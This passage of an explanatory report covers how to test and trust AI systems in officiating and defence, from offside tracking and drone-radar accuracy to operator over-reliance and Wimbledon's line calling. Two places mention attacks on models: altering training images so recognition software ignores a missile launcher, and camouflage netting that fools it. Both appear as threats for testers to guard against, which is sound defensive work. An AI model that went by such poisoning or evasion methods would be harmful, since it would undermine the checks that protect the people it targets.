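FIFA has also tried changing the rule. In a trial in the Canadian Premier League that began in April 2026, an attacker was onside if any part of the body that can score was level with or behind the second-last defender. FIFA (2026) described this as requiring a gap, or "daylight", between the two players before officials could give offside. The new rule would have moved the boundary by about the width of a body, but officials would still have needed to measure whether there was a gap of 1 cm. *Pas 108 ndeshjesh testimi, FIFA merr vendim mbi idenë e Wengerit* (Morina, 2026)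 summarises a report in The Times that FIFA was set to abandon the idea after 108 test matches.

The World Cup system uses a separate margin for automatic alerts. It now alerts the assistant referee directly if a player is more than 10 cm offside, compared with 50 cm in an earlier version, according to Open Magazine's *FIFA’s New AI Offside Tech Promises Faster Calls at World Cup 2026*. A person still needs to check closer cases. If errors followed the bell curve above, a 10 cm alert would almost never be wrong. But the curve does not cover players lying on the ground or standing in a crowd, both of which Open Magazine mentions as difficulties. FIFA approved a method for testing the new version, and an independent body validated the system in use, according to a FIFA text reproduced by Refereeing World (2026).

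The alert covers only a player's position. Officials still decide whether an offside player who never touches the ball has interfered, for example by blocking the goalkeeper's view. Cameras can help show whether the view was blocked, but interference is partly a matter of judgement, so testers lack the kind of ground truth they have for position.

### What JSP 936 requires for reliability

FIFA can test offside systems by setting a definition of offside and paying players to act it out. The British Ministry of Defence has to cover systems as different as bomb-disposal robots and planning software, so it sets duties for project teams instead of a test. Under the ministry's JSP 936, a reliable system must work correctly within acceptable performance limits, respond appropriately to inputs it was not designed for, and be secure. It should also recover from failure and be easy to correct and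 update.

The table applies the main duties to the invented case of the Army's traffic software.

| Duty | What it could mean for the Army's software |
|---|---|
| Set performance targets and demonstrate them with confidence that matches the risk | In daylight, the software marks at most 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000 as military |
| Define and demonstrate the response to inputs outside the design that the team can reasonably expect | In smoke or at dusk, the software stops marking vehicles and tells the operator |
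| Analyse security threats, including those to suppliers and data | The team checks whether anyone could alter the training images so that the model ignores a missile launcher |
| Analyse how the system could fail and reduce the effects | If the video freezes, the software stops sending locations that are out of date |
| Consider failures that spread between connected systems | A wrong location does not pass from the software into a shared map that other units treat as confirmed |

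The team must tell the person who owns the risk about any known vulnerability or failure that it can't design out. A commander may be able to deal with a weakness that an engineer cannot, perhaps by keeping the system away from places where the enemy can exploit it.

The ministry concedes that a team is unlikely to identify every input the system was not designed to handle, so it asks only about those the team can reasonably expect. That is fair to the engineers, but an enemy will look for inputs they could not reasonably expect.

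#### At least as good as before

If the AI replaces or supports an existing method, the team must consider whether the old performance targets are still acceptable. If they are, the ministry suggests it may be appropriate to show that the new system is "Globally At Least Equivalent". For example, if analysts mistake 2% of civilian vehicles for military ones, the software would need to do no worse overall.

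Doing better than the existing method is often a more sensible standard than perfection, and it stops a team from rejecting a useful system for mistakes that people make more often. Testing against this standard also takes fewer trials if the existing method is poor. About 150 trials without an error are enough to support an error rate below 2%.

Comparing the software with human analysts requires measuring how well the analysts perform under the same conditions, which armies may not have done. An overall comparison can also hide a change in who suffers from the mistakes. Suppose analysts wrongly mark 20 of 1,000 civilian vehicles as military, including one ambulance, while the software wrongly marks 15, including ten ambulances. The software makes fewer mistakes overall but puts the wounded at much greater risk. The team should therefore compare the results for each group that the ministry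 requires it to identify, as well as in total.

### Three thousand trials without an error

By the same calculation as for tennis, a team needs about 3,000 independent trials without an error to show with 95% confidence that the true error rate is no higher than the target of 1 in 1,000. If one error occurs, it needs about 4,700 trials in total. For a rate of 1 in 10,000, it needs about 30,000 trials without an error.

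A team can easily collect 3,000 images by filming 20 lorries from 150 angles each, but the system may succeed or fail on all the images of a lorry together. The test may then amount to only 20 independent trials, which would put the upper bound on the error rate at about 14%.

Whoever sets the target also has to state which error it limits. Suppose the drone films 10,000 civilian vehicles and 10 military ones. At an error rate of 1 in 1,000, the software marks about 10 civilian vehicles as military and finds nearly all 10 military ones. About half the vehicles it marks are then civilian, although it is right 99.9% of the time. An operator who knows only the 99.9% figure will probably trust the marks far too much.

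#### What an adversary does to the result

Statisticians can draw conclusions from 3,000 trials because they assume that future cases will resemble the ones in the test. An enemy has a strong incentive to make that assumption false. For example, a certain pattern of netting might fool the software every time but appear on only 1 in 5,000 vehicles. More than half of random samples of 3,000 vehicles would include none with that pattern. The team could then pass its test and correctly claim that the error rate was below 1 in 1,000. But once the enemy discovered the pattern and put it on every launcher, the software would miss them all.

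More random trials would hardly help in testing a military recognition system. A team has to pay people to try to defeat the system, give them time and access, and measure how long they take to succeed. This still doesn't yield an error rate that holds in war, because the result depends on how clever the testers are compared with the enemy. But a commander can learn from it what kind of effort would defeat the system.

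The environment can change even without an enemy's involvement. If the software errs on 1 in 1,000 vehicles on dry ground but 1 in 20 in snow, a summer test will not measure the error rate in snow. When snow covers 30% of an area, the overall error rate rises to about 1.6%, or 16 times the target. The Army can avoid some of these errors by switching the software off outside its tested conditions, as long as the software or the operator can detect when conditions have changed.

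Few measured results for military recognition systems are available to outsiders. ATRACT's published accuracy, for example, seems to rest on only a handful of clips. Buyers also have no agreed public test for comparing products. Sofia and colleagues' white paper on software in defence lists basic adversarial testing as work for 2026–2027 and an open robustness benchmark for 2027–2029.

### How a counter-drone system can reach 85%

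Buyers therefore often depend on a supplier's own figure. *Probability Hacking and the Design of Trustworthy ML for Signal Processing* (Janssens and Middeldorp, 2026) uses two invented scenarios to show how such a figure can mislead. Both concern radar that uses machine learning to detect small drones, which are hard to pick out because they fly low, among reflections from the ground and buildings.

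In the military scenario, NATO forces urgently need a radar with an accuracy of at least 85%. A manufacturer delivers a system with a reported score above that threshold. After the purchase, the military asks how the model was developed and tested, but the manufacturer refuses to say, citing trade secrets. The manufacturer had trained the model only on data from clear, dry days, and an employee had manipulated the data to get the score above the threshold. During a hailstorm, the system triggers too early. The commander believes the warning and fires at once, leaving no time to reload when the real attack comes, and the enemy destroys the base.

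Janssens and Middeldorp call this probability hacking, after the practice of trying different analyses until one gives the desired result. They give no worked figures, but it is easy to see how little dishonesty it takes. Suppose there are 1,000 test recordings of drones:

| | Clear weather | Bad weather | Total | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All recordings | 720 of 800 detected | 80 of 200 detected | 800 of 1,000 | 80% |
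| After excluding 150 bad-weather recordings as "poor quality" | 720 of 800 detected | 20 of 50 detected | 740 of 850 | 87% |

The same system fails in the first row and passes in the second. It still misses six out of ten drones in bad weather. Excluding bad-weather radar recordings may sound reasonable, because rain and hail make them worse.

A supplier can also report a high score without falsifying any result, by repeating the test and reporting the best one. If a system's true accuracy is 82%, it has about a 16% chance of scoring at least 85% on a test with 200 recordings. If the supplier runs ten such tests on fresh recordings, the chance that the best score is at least 85% rises to about 82%.

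In the other scenario, a start-up wins a contract to protect civilian events. It tested its system in towns and the countryside, but trained and validated it only on fixed-wing drones, which look like small aeroplanes. At a large public event, attackers use a drone with rotors, and the system misses it. Janssens and Middeldorp count this as probability hacking too, even though nobody meant to mislead. That seems to stretch the term, since the start-up did not choose among results. Its data were unrepresentative, and fixing that requires different data more than stricter rules on analysis.

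Their remedy is preregistration, which medical researchers also use. Before testing, the supplier records which data it will use and why, what errors the data may contain, and how it will measure performance. It then adds every later update to the record. This would have exposed the missing recordings in the table above and made it harder to hide nine disappointing tests.

They also believe, too optimistically, that openness about the design would have prevented the failure at the public event. The authority in the scenario had only ever faced fixed-wing drones and assumed that it always would, so it might have read "fixed-wing only" and seen no problem. Registration also can't stop an employee from falsifying data. A stronger safeguard would be for the buyer to keep its own test recordings, including some of hail and drones with rotors, and never show them to the supplier. The ITF similarly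 separates the person operating the high-speed camera from the person operating the line-calling system.

Janssens and Middeldorp argue that the level of accuracy matters less than whether the figure is trustworthy. They are right that a high threshold gives suppliers a reason to cheat. But even a trustworthy figure of 40% in bad weather would be a good reason not to buy the radar for a place where it often hails. A better contract would set a separate minimum accuracy for each important condition, measured on the buyer's recordings.

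The scenarios are fiction, so they tell us how a figure can mislead and not how often it happens.

### Safety cases

If tests alone don't provide enough evidence, engineers can combine their results with other evidence in a safety case. This is a written argument that explains why the evidence supports the claim that a system is safe enough for a particular use in particular conditions. The Ministry of Defence cites a definition of "safe" as freedom from "unacceptable or intolerable levels of harm", not from all harm.

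For the Army's software, the claim might be: "In daylight and clear weather, within the mapped area, at most 1 civilian vehicle in 1,000 reaches the artillery as a target." The team could test this directly with 3,000 trials of the software and its operators together. It could also divide the claim into smaller ones:

| Smaller claim | Evidence | What would undermine it |
|---|---|---|
| The software marks at most 1 civilian vehicle in 50 | 150 vehicles without an error | The vehicles in the test were too similar |
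| Operators miss at most 1 in 20 of the software's mistakes | 59 mistakes shown to operators, who catch them all | Operators were fresh, or knew that it was a test |
| The software stops outside its conditions | Flights at dusk, in smoke and across the boundary | Conditions that the team did not think of |
| An enemy cannot easily cause civilian vehicles to look military | Attempts by a separate team to fool the software | The enemy is more inventive |

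One in 50 multiplied by one in 20 is one in 1,000, so the team has supported the main figure with 209 trials instead of 3,000. Because each result has 95% confidence, the team can be at least 90% confident that both hold. Engineers like to break up a claim because doing so can greatly reduce the number of trials needed.

The multiplication is only valid if the team tested operators on the kind of mistakes the software makes. A tractor that the software mistakes for a rocket launcher may look like one to a tired soldier too. If operators miss half of these hard cases, 1 civilian vehicle in 100 is still misidentified, ten times the claimed rate. Software that made no errors in 150 trials has also produced no mistakes to show the operators, so the team would have to collect them elsewhere or make them up, and invented mistakes are probably easier to spot.

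FIFA uses similar reasoning when it tests lines, ball tracking, skeletal tracking and alerts separately. A system could pass each test and still go wrong if small errors in timing and position added up, so FIFA is right to also require a final trial of the product. The Army would also need some trials of the whole chain, from the drone to the artillery, even if there were far fewer than 3,000.

A safety case lets a reviewer see and challenge each assumption, which a single accuracy figure does not. The team can also include evidence that can't be expressed as an error rate, such as a design that physically prevents the software from firing a weapon.

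The people who write a safety case usually want the system approved, so they may look for evidence in its favour and stop when they have enough. In 2006 a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan and crashed, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave, who led the official review, concluded in 2009 that the aircraft's safety case had failed to identify the dangers behind the fire, and that the people involved had widely assumed the Nimrod was safe because it had flown for 30 years. One response is to pay an independent reviewer to write a case that the system is unsafe, and to require the team to answer it.

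Nobody can calculate how convincing an argument is. Two competent reviewers may disagree about the same case, and there is no pass mark like those in tennis to settle the matter. A long document can also make a weak argument harder to notice. It helps if the team states in advance which result would make it withdraw the claim, such as operators missing more than 3 of 59 mistakes.

AI makes it harder to keep a safety case up to date. Sofia and colleagues describe a "lifecycle paradox" in which armed forces buy hardware over decades, while the software on it may need updates within days or hours. A new model may make different mistakes, which could invalidate the evidence on both the software's error rate and its operators. The test of whether the software stops at the map boundary might still be valid if a separate program enforces the boundary. A team that records these dependencies can repeat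 only the tests that an update affects. Sofia and colleagues expect demonstrations of this kind of incremental certification in 2027–2029.

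## Measuring whether users trust a system the right amount

The Army's safety case holds only if operators catch at least 19 of every 20 mistakes the software makes, which depends partly on how far they trust it. Operators who simply trusted the software more would probably accept more of its correct marks, but also more of its wrong ones. The Army should therefore aim for calibrated trust, where operators follow the software when it is right and overrule it when it is wrong. The US military's research agency, DARPA (2024), wants AI to reach a point where "we're willing to trust it and not be foolish to do so".

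The right amount of trust can change within minutes. The European Defence Agency describes a fictional operator whose armed drone can finish an attack by itself if jamming cuts the signal. The drone's AI cannot tell friendly vehicles from enemy ones, and dust may confuse its tracking. She confirms an autonomous attack only after a teammate tells her that the enemy vehicles are still far from friendly forces. If the vehicles were a few kilometres closer to those forces, the same trust would be reckless. The agency suggests giving operators an estimate of the drone's chance of success in the current conditions.

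### Over-reliance and under-reliance

Users over-rely on a system when they accept wrong advice and under-rely on it when they reject correct advice. In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments that tried to measure these errors. They warn against only counting how often people agree with an AI, because someone who accepts everything from a mostly accurate system will seem to rely on it well.

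A better test records each person's answer before and after the advice, which gives two rates:

correct switching rate = wrong first answers corrected after right advice ÷ all wrong first answers that met right advice

correct holding rate = right first answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ all right first answers that met wrong advice

A low switching rate indicates under-reliance, and a low holding rate indicates over-reliance. Suppose two operators each classify the same 100 vehicles as military or civilian. Each would get 80 right alone, and the software gets 90 right.

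| First answer | Software's advice | Vehicles | Right in the end, operator A | Right in the end, operator B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 72 | 72 | 72 |
| Wrong | Right | 18 | 17 | 12 |
| Right | Wrong | 8 | 1 | 6 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | | 100 | 90 | 90 |

Both operators improve from 80% to 90%, and a manager who looked only at accuracy would be pleased with both. But A's correct holding rate is only 12.5%. If the eight vehicles behind that figure were civilian, A recognised all of them as civilian and then let the software change the answer on seven. B's correct holding rate is 75%, but B is too stubborn, with a switching rate of 67% against A's 94%.

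The difference becomes obvious when the software gets worse. Suppose snow reduces its accuracy to 60%, while the operators' own accuracy and their two rates stay the same. A's final accuracy falls to about 63%, below the 80% A could manage without the software, while B still gets 80% right.

Measuring the holding rate takes more than 100 vehicles, because good software makes few mistakes to test with. One success in eight gives a 95% confidence interval of 0.3% to 53% for A's true rate. The tester can plant extra mistakes, but operators who see many of them will become suspicious. Scattering them thinly through long sessions would be better, but it is expensive.

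The test also differs from the operator's real work. In 20 of the 22 experiments that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, people gave their own answer before seeing the AI's. An operator watching live video with the AI's marks already on it never forms that first answer, so a holding rate measured in the laboratory may be higher than the rate in real use. Twenty of the studies also used novices. The review gives little reason to expect an easy remedy. Measures intended to improve reliance helped in seven studies, made it worse in five and had no clear effect in six.

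### Experiments on identifying targets

*What is Human in Judgment?* (Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin, 2026) provides the best recent military evidence. It compared 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, with 702 members of the public from nine countries who were of similar age and had attended university. Each person had 7 or 10 seconds to classify an aircraft as friendly or hostile from the shape of its wings and tail. In most rounds, an adviser described as either an AI or a human analyst then recommended an answer, and the person could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

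In the easier rounds with AI advice, members of the public switched to a wrong answer in 9.0% of trials and cadets in 3.9%. Those percentages include trials in which the advice was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates from the study's statistical model were 18.2% for the public and 8.3% for the cadets.

These figures understate over-reliance, because some people had already chosen the wrong answer and didn't need to switch to agree with the bad advice. In practice rounds, the cadets were right 77% of the time and the public 52%, barely better than chance. If each group did as well in the easier rounds as in practice, the cadets kept roughly 89% of their initially correct answers and the public 65%. Skill probably explains some of this gap, since a person who is guessing has little reason to resist advice. The cadets still did better after the model adjusted for practice scores.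 But the public took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, so the study cannot show that West Point's training made the difference.

Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45% of trials, and infer that whatever protects cadets from bad advice does not make them readier to take good advice. That inference looks unsafe. About half the advice was correct, so the figure implies that cadets failed to switch in roughly nine out of ten trials where it was correct. Most of them had probably given the right answer already, so the measure seems to count agreement with the advice as rejection. This seems a larger problem than the one the researchers acknowledge, which is that their measure cannot distinguish distrust from confidence in a first answer. The study therefore provides little evidence about under-reliance.

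The cadets switched nearly twice as often when the adviser was said to have "undergone extensive testing" as when testing was said to be still under way. The description made little difference to the public. Kahn and colleagues treat the cadets' response as a sign of good calibration. It would be in ordinary life, but in the experiment the description was unrelated to whether the advice was right. Paying attention to test claims protects an officer well only if the supplier's claims are honest.

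Earlier experiments found much heavier over-reliance. *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024) used a simulated drone mission with two civilian samples. Participants saw eight images in quick succession, each marked as enemy or civilian, and then had to recall how one of them had been marked. A robot then agreed or disagreed with their answer at random.

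| | 135 participants | 423 participants |
|---|---|---|
| Right before the robot spoke | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their answer when it disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Right after it disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |

The participants did not know that the advice was random, and the robot told the first group that it could process images but was fallible, so deferring to it was less foolish than it looks from the numbers. Random agreement also did some damage by raising people's confidence in their own answers by about 16 points on a 100-point scale. In the invented example, both operators would probably have felt surer about the two vehicles that they and the software got wrong together. An older experiment, *People Copy the Actions of Artificial Intelligence*, found that 35% of participants similarly followed an AI in naming a particular person as a terrorist, while nobody chose that person without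 the AI's advice.

The studies differ in many ways, including what participants could check, which matters for design. In the easier rounds at West Point, cadets could compare the aircraft with a guide, while Holbrook's participants had only their memory of a briefly shown image. An operator who can replay the video or check a second sensor has some basis for disagreeing with the software, but a warning that the AI may be wrong does not show the operator when it is wrong. Kahn and colleagues also cite a review which found that people accepted more bad advice from consistently accurate automation than from automation whose accuracy varied, so improving the software may make its remaining mistakes harder to catch.

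The evidence from officiating is less direct. Almog and colleagues' tennis data suggest that line officials changed how they called close balls once a machine could correct them. But a tennis umpire must accept the machine's call on a review, so the data cannot show over-reliance. The two rates would suit football better, because a video official confirms the offside decision that the software proposes. Testers could ask officials to judge recorded incidents, show them the software's proposals, including a few with misplaced lines or mistimed kicks, and count how many of these errors the officials correct.

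### What questionnaires miss

Asking people how much they trust a system is much easier than planting mistakes. *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks* (Ranes, Vogl and Atchley, 2025) checked whether the answers predict behaviour. Seventeen serving US military aviators completed four sessions of simulated flying tasks, with automation available for each task. They filled in one questionnaire about their general tendency to trust technology and another after each session about the automation they had just used.

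The first questionnaire predicted the answers to the second, but neither predicted how much the aviators used the automation. The aviators handed over tasks more often when those tasks kept changing, such as tracking a target, and followed the system's prompts more often under heavy workload. With 17 people, a simple correlation would have to reach about 0.48 to be statistically significant, so the study could easily have missed a moderate relationship. Still, the results don't support using a questionnaire instead of watching what operators do.

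The West Point study supports the same conclusion with a larger sample. On a trust scale from 0 to 1, the cadets averaged 0.61 and the public 0.59, but the cadets accepted bad advice about half as often. A team that chose operators by questionnaire would have seen almost no difference between the groups, or worried slightly more about the cadets.

For *AI, trust, and the war room* (2026), Lushenko asked senior US officers in October 2023 to rate their trust in hypothetical military AI. On a scale from 0 to 1, average trust was 0.70 for the most precise systems and 0.59 for the least precise. Officers also trusted AI more for collecting intelligence than for strikes, and more under international regulation. These sensible preferences could help a ministry understand why officers resist a system. But Lushenko told the officers how precise each system was, and a questionnaire cannot test whether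 they could work that out for themselves in the field, as they would have to.

The word "trustworthiness" on a questionnaire can mislead. *Understanding AI Trustworthiness* (Mehrotra, Huang and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use it both for an objective property of a system and for a user's impression of that system. A supplier could therefore truthfully advertise a high trustworthiness score that came entirely from satisfied users.

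### The Dstl and DARPA triage trial

Military medics often face choices with no agreed right answer, such as whether to treat an injured attacker or the victim first. In October 2025, Dstl, the British defence ministry's laboratory, and DARPA tested whether medics would hand such choices to a decision-maker that shared their priorities. ATRACT, by contrast, leaves the decision with the medic. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) calls the first arrangement delegation and the second consultation.

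The trial took place at Merville Barracks in Colchester and at Brize Norton in Oxfordshire. Medics from 16 Medical Regiment took part, according to ParaData, an archive of British airborne forces. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes the procedure:

1. The medics worked through mass-casualty scenarios, first on a computer and then in virtual reality, so that researchers could measure their priorities. These included how much weight a medic gave to a patient's blame for the situation, likely quality of life, likely length of life, and membership of a similar military unit.
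2. An AI imitated the reasoning of a lead medic whose priorities either matched or clashed with the participant's.
3. The participant reviewed this "medic's" decisions and said whether they would trust it enough to delegate to it.
4. Only afterwards did the researchers reveal that the "medic" was an AI.

Dstl published this account in March 2026 without the number of participants, the scoring method or any results. UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* reported that the analysis was still going on. The trial therefore does not yet show whether British medics would trust such a system.

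*Context-specific Pluralistic AI Alignment in Military Medical Decision Making*, by McVay, de Visser and colleagues, American participants in the same DARPA programme (In the Moment), reports on 64 military medical staff, most of them probably combat medics. The researchers scored each person's priorities, then showed them decisions by an AI set to match those priorities, an AI set to clash with them and an unadjusted baseline. Participants gave higher trust ratings to AIs that matched their priorities more closely, but the correlation was only 0.22 to 0.23, so alignment accounted for about 5% of the variation in trust. Alignment made more difference when participants had to delegate to either the matched AI or the baseline, and they chose the matched one 85% of the time.

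Smith, Bedoya and colleagues (2025) ran a pilot study in the programme with 263 civilians who had no medical training, reported in *AI Trust and Alignment in High-Stakes Decision-Making Environments*. The odds of a higher trust rating were 1.87 times as great when the AI made the same choice as the participant. Ratings were lower without explanations, but that difference was not statistically significant. Explanations helped most when the person already agreed with the AI. If that holds up, explanations may be a poor way to calibrate trust, because the people who most need a reason to reconsider are those who agree with a bad decision.

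By hiding the AI, the British researchers prevented medics' general opinions of AI from affecting their judgement of its decisions. Under the original plan, described by DARPA (2022), medical professionals would also have compared an aligned algorithm, a baseline and a human without knowing which was which. But a medic who would delegate to an apparent colleague may refuse after learning that the colleague is software. The results may therefore not apply to a deployed system, since it would be hard to hide this from its users.

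A more basic limitation is that these experiments measure willingness to trust but cannot show whether the trust is deserved. If a dilemma has no right answer, advice about it can't be counted as right or wrong, so neither of the two rates can be calculated. The priorities a user shares with an AI may also be bad. A medic who favours soldiers from their own unit would presumably like an AI that did the same, but the First Geneva Convention allows priority in treatment only for urgent medical reasons.

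Researchers could learn more by including casualties for whom there is a right answer, such as a soldier with heavy bleeding that a tourniquet would stop. They could then have the matched AI make a few obvious clinical errors. If medics kept delegating to it because they liked its priorities, the alignment would have caused over-reliance.

### Whether a machine can be trusted at all

Duenser and Douglas report that some philosophers think people can rely on technology but cannot trust it. On this view, trust involves expecting someone to recognise that you depend on them and to answer for letting you down. A medic whose tourniquet strap snaps may be angry with the manufacturer but would not feel betrayed by the strap, whereas the medic could rightly feel betrayed by a colleague who promised to watch a patient and wandered off. *Not someone, but something* (2025) makes a similar point about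 medicine, where clinicians take on personal and professional responsibility in return for patients' trust, while an AI does not even perceive that a patient is trusting it.

The usual reply is that when users trust a system, they rely on the machine and trust the people who supply it. A medic who uses triage software trusts its developers to have tested it honestly and to report faults. This view explains why a failure can still feel like a betrayal, and it keeps responsibility with people who can bear it. Duenser and Douglas warn that treating an AI as a moral agent could help its developers avoid accountability.

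The reply works well for deciding whether to buy a system, but less well for deciding whether to follow it at a particular moment. An honest supplier's software still makes mistakes, and trusting the supplier will not help an operator spot them. A user also does not need to trust the supplier if independent tests are good enough.

Heather Roff and David Danks take a different position in a 2018 paper summarised on a British training card, *What does “trust” mean in relation to AI systems?* They accept that predictability is enough for simple tools, but argue that operators of weapons that adapt to a changing battlefield need something closer to trust between people, based on understanding the system's values, beliefs and dispositions. DARPA's matched decision-makers could be seen as an attempt to provide this. However, even an AI that ranked casualties exactly as a medic does could not be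 held accountable for the result, so it would not satisfy the philosophers who reserve trust for accountable agents.

Much of this dispute is about a word. Engineers generally define trust as an attitude towards anything that might help a person under uncertainty, and on that definition people plainly do trust machines. But the choice of view affects what a principle called "trust" should require:

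- If machines can only be relied on, the principle should be renamed "appropriate reliance". For the Army, a criterion might be that operators who have recognised a vehicle as civilian keep that answer in at least 95 of 100 trials when the software wrongly marks it as military.
- If trust belongs to the people behind the system, the principle should set duties for them. The supplier might have to report every known fault within a week and let the buyer run its own tests.
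- If operators must understand an adaptive system's dispositions, they should have to predict what it will do in unfamiliar situations before they use it in earnest.

A careful buyer could adopt all three requirements without deciding which of the three philosophical views is right. None of these views supports accepting a system because most users say they trust it, which is the easiest criterion to meet.

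## Finding out whether the people affected accept a system

Measuring operators' trust leaves out many of the people whose acceptance matters. For example, a farmer whose tractor the Army's recognition software has marked cannot overrule the software, as an operator who doubts it can, and may never learn that it exists.

In tennis, the operators are the technicians who run the line-calling system and the chair umpire who works with it. The players are subject to its decisions, the tour or tournament chooses it, and the public watches. In defence, the equivalent groups are soldiers, anyone the system might help to attack or protect, the defence ministry and taxpayers. A single approval figure for all these groups can mislead. If a tournament surveys 900 fans and 100 players, and 80% of the fans but only 20% of the players approve of its system, it could truthfully report 74% approval.

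### Surveys, use, complaints and compliance

| Measure | What it can reveal | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Surveys | The views of people who would not speak up in public | People outside the sample; answers also depend on wording and timing |
| Use | Whether people choose the system when they have an alternative | The views of people who have no alternative |
| Complaints | Which failures bother people, and why | People who think complaining is pointless or don't know that AI was involved |
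| Compliance | Whether the system's decisions take effect | People who obey only because refusing would cost them too much |

Compliance is the easiest of these to observe and usually the least informative. Nearly every tennis player plays on after a disputed call, because refusing would mean losing the match. Use has a similar problem. Before 2025, tournaments on the ATP Tour, the men's professional circuit, could choose whether to have live line calling. Many chose to have it, which is good evidence that organisers accepted it, but not that players did, since the players didn't make the choice.

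### Live line calling at Wimbledon in 2025

The ATP made live line calling standard across its tour from 2025. Its announcement cites "extensive research" among people involved in tennis, including fans, who rated accuracy and consistency as the most important factors in assessing a line-calling system, but it gives no sample size or percentages. The finding also supports the decision less than it seems to, because someone can value accuracy most and still object to a particular machine. People may not think to mention something they have always had, such as a line judge's hand signal, until it is gone.

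Wimbledon replaced its line judges in the same year. Debbie Jevans, chair of the All England Club, which runs the tournament, said that "the players wanted it". Aryna Sabalenka, then ranked first in the world, liked no longer having to decide whether to contest a call, according to Journal-News' *Wimbledon gets rid of line judges in favor of recorded voices*, and Frances Tiafoe did not notice during his first match that the line judges had gone. On the second day of the tournament, TNT Sports' *'Wimbledon should never change any rule'* (2025) reported that others disliked the break with tradition or found the recorded calls too quiet.

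Within the week, Jack Draper and Emma Raducanu questioned the accuracy of calls after losing their matches. Raducanu said she did not trust the system and thought other players would say the same.

The worst failure came on Sunday 6 July, in Anastasia Pavlyuchenkova's match against Sonay Kartal on Centre Court. BBC's *'Human error'* reports that the operators had mistakenly switched off the tracking on part of one side of the court. It stayed off for a game and missed three calls. The umpire, Nico Helwerth, did not know it was off and called the first two balls out himself. When Kartal hit the third ball long, no call came and Pavlyuchenkova stopped. An "out" call would have won her the game. Helwerth halted play, telephoned to check the system and ordered the players to replay the point. Kartal won the replayed point and went on to win the game.

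If the system fails to make a call, the rules require the umpire to make it, and the players replay the point only if the umpire can't tell whether the ball was in. Pavlyuchenkova said Helwerth told her after the match that he had seen the ball land out. If so, she should have had the point. She won the match anyway, but said the game had been stolen from her. Kartal, who had gained from the replay, called it "the fairest way" (Lethbridge Herald, 2025).

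The club first said the system had been off for the point in question, and later that it had been off for the whole game. It apologised to both players, blamed human error, and said it still had full confidence in the accuracy of the ball tracking. According to *Wimbledon chiefs retain confidence in line-calling tech despite Sunday’s blunder* (Crooks, 2025), club officials were also confident the failure would not happen again. The club then told Sky Sports it had changed the system.

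Two days later, a different technical problem interrupted the quarter-final between Taylor Fritz and Karen Khachanov. The umpire announced a malfunction and had the point replayed. The club attributed the error to the timing of Fritz's serve, according to EssentiallySports. Khachanov, who lost, said he preferred line umpires and that without them the court felt "too big, too alone".

For 2026, Wimbledon introduced video review on six courts, with no limit on players' requests. The club also began to show "out" and "fault" on scoreboards in response to feedback from the previous year (Associated Press, 2026). This should help with a complaint unrelated to accuracy. A deaf player had said that without hand signals she often didn't know whether she had won a point.

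The video review covers an umpire's judgement calls, such as whether a ball bounced twice. Players still cannot challenge the electronic line calls, according to Reuters' *Wimbledon to introduce video review technology* (2026). After her own match, Pavlyuchenkova had asked for video checks, but the club's examples of reviewable decisions do not include a ball that the system fails to call. In June 2026 another line-calling fault stopped play on every court during qualifying, two days after an earlier problem, according to Reuters' *عطل تقني يوقف تصفيات ويمبلدون* (2026).

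### Why high accuracy did not satisfy the players

Judged by the average error rate, the three missed calls hardly matter. Wimbledon's singles draws contain 254 matches. If each has about 679 bounces, the average in the professional men's matches that Almog and colleagues studied, there are around 170,000 bounces in total, and three missed calls are fewer than 2 per 100,000 bounces.

However, all three came in one game and on one player's side of the net, and at least one of them was obvious. Players can see when a ball lands well out and the system fails to call it, but they can't see whether the system is right about a ball that lands 3 mm from the line, where it most improves on human officials. A system can therefore be much more accurate than line judges and still make the mistakes that look worst, because line judges may miss close calls but hardly ever miss obvious ones.

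The club's statement about ball tracking was also irrelevant, because a player depends on the whole service, including the operators, the loudspeakers and an umpire who knows when to step in. The service was poor in that game, even if the tracking software had no fault.

Players also lost a way to challenge calls. From 2007 to 2024, they could ask for an electronic review of a line judge's call at Wimbledon. A player who thinks the live system has made a mistake can only complain. Raducanu asked "what can you do?", and Iga Swiatek, who also had doubts, said she "has to trust" the calls. An organiser who looked only at whether players complied would count both as satisfied.

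Nobody seems to have published a survey of the players from before and after the tournament, so we can't tell how many changed their minds. Journalists also tend to interview players after a controversy, and both Draper and Raducanu had just lost. But Pavlyuchenkova won and was still angry, so disappointment at losing can't explain all the criticism.

Whether people accept a system also depends on the alternative. In June 2026 the Indian player Sumit Nagal criticised an umpire who had refused to inspect a ball mark on clay at a Challenger event, the level below the main tour. According to IANS's *Sumit Nagal Slams Umpiring, Urges ATP to Use Tech* (2026), he called for more technology and asked why players pay fines for their mistakes when umpires do not. Khachanov, who had just seen a machine fail, wanted people back. A survey question such as "are you satisfied with line calling?" would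 record both players as unhappy without showing that they want opposite things, so it is better to ask people to choose between specific arrangements.

### Baseball keeps the umpire's call

In an internal Major League Baseball (MLB) poll of players and field staff in Triple-A, the highest minor league, 54% preferred a system in which the umpire calls each pitch and players can challenge the call. Another 38% preferred umpires alone, and 8% wanted a machine to call every pitch. Michigan Public's *MLB will allow players to challenge balls and strikes starting in 2026* (2025) quotes MLB's commissioner, Rob Manfred, as saying that this preference was a key factor in choosing the challenge format.

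In the system MLB introduced for the 2026 season, the umpire calls each pitch a ball or a strike. The batter, pitcher or catcher can immediately challenge the call by tapping their head, and the scoreboard then shows where Hawk-Eye's cameras tracked the pitch. Each team starts with two challenges and loses one only when the umpire was right. In trials before the 2025 season, a challenge took about 14 seconds.

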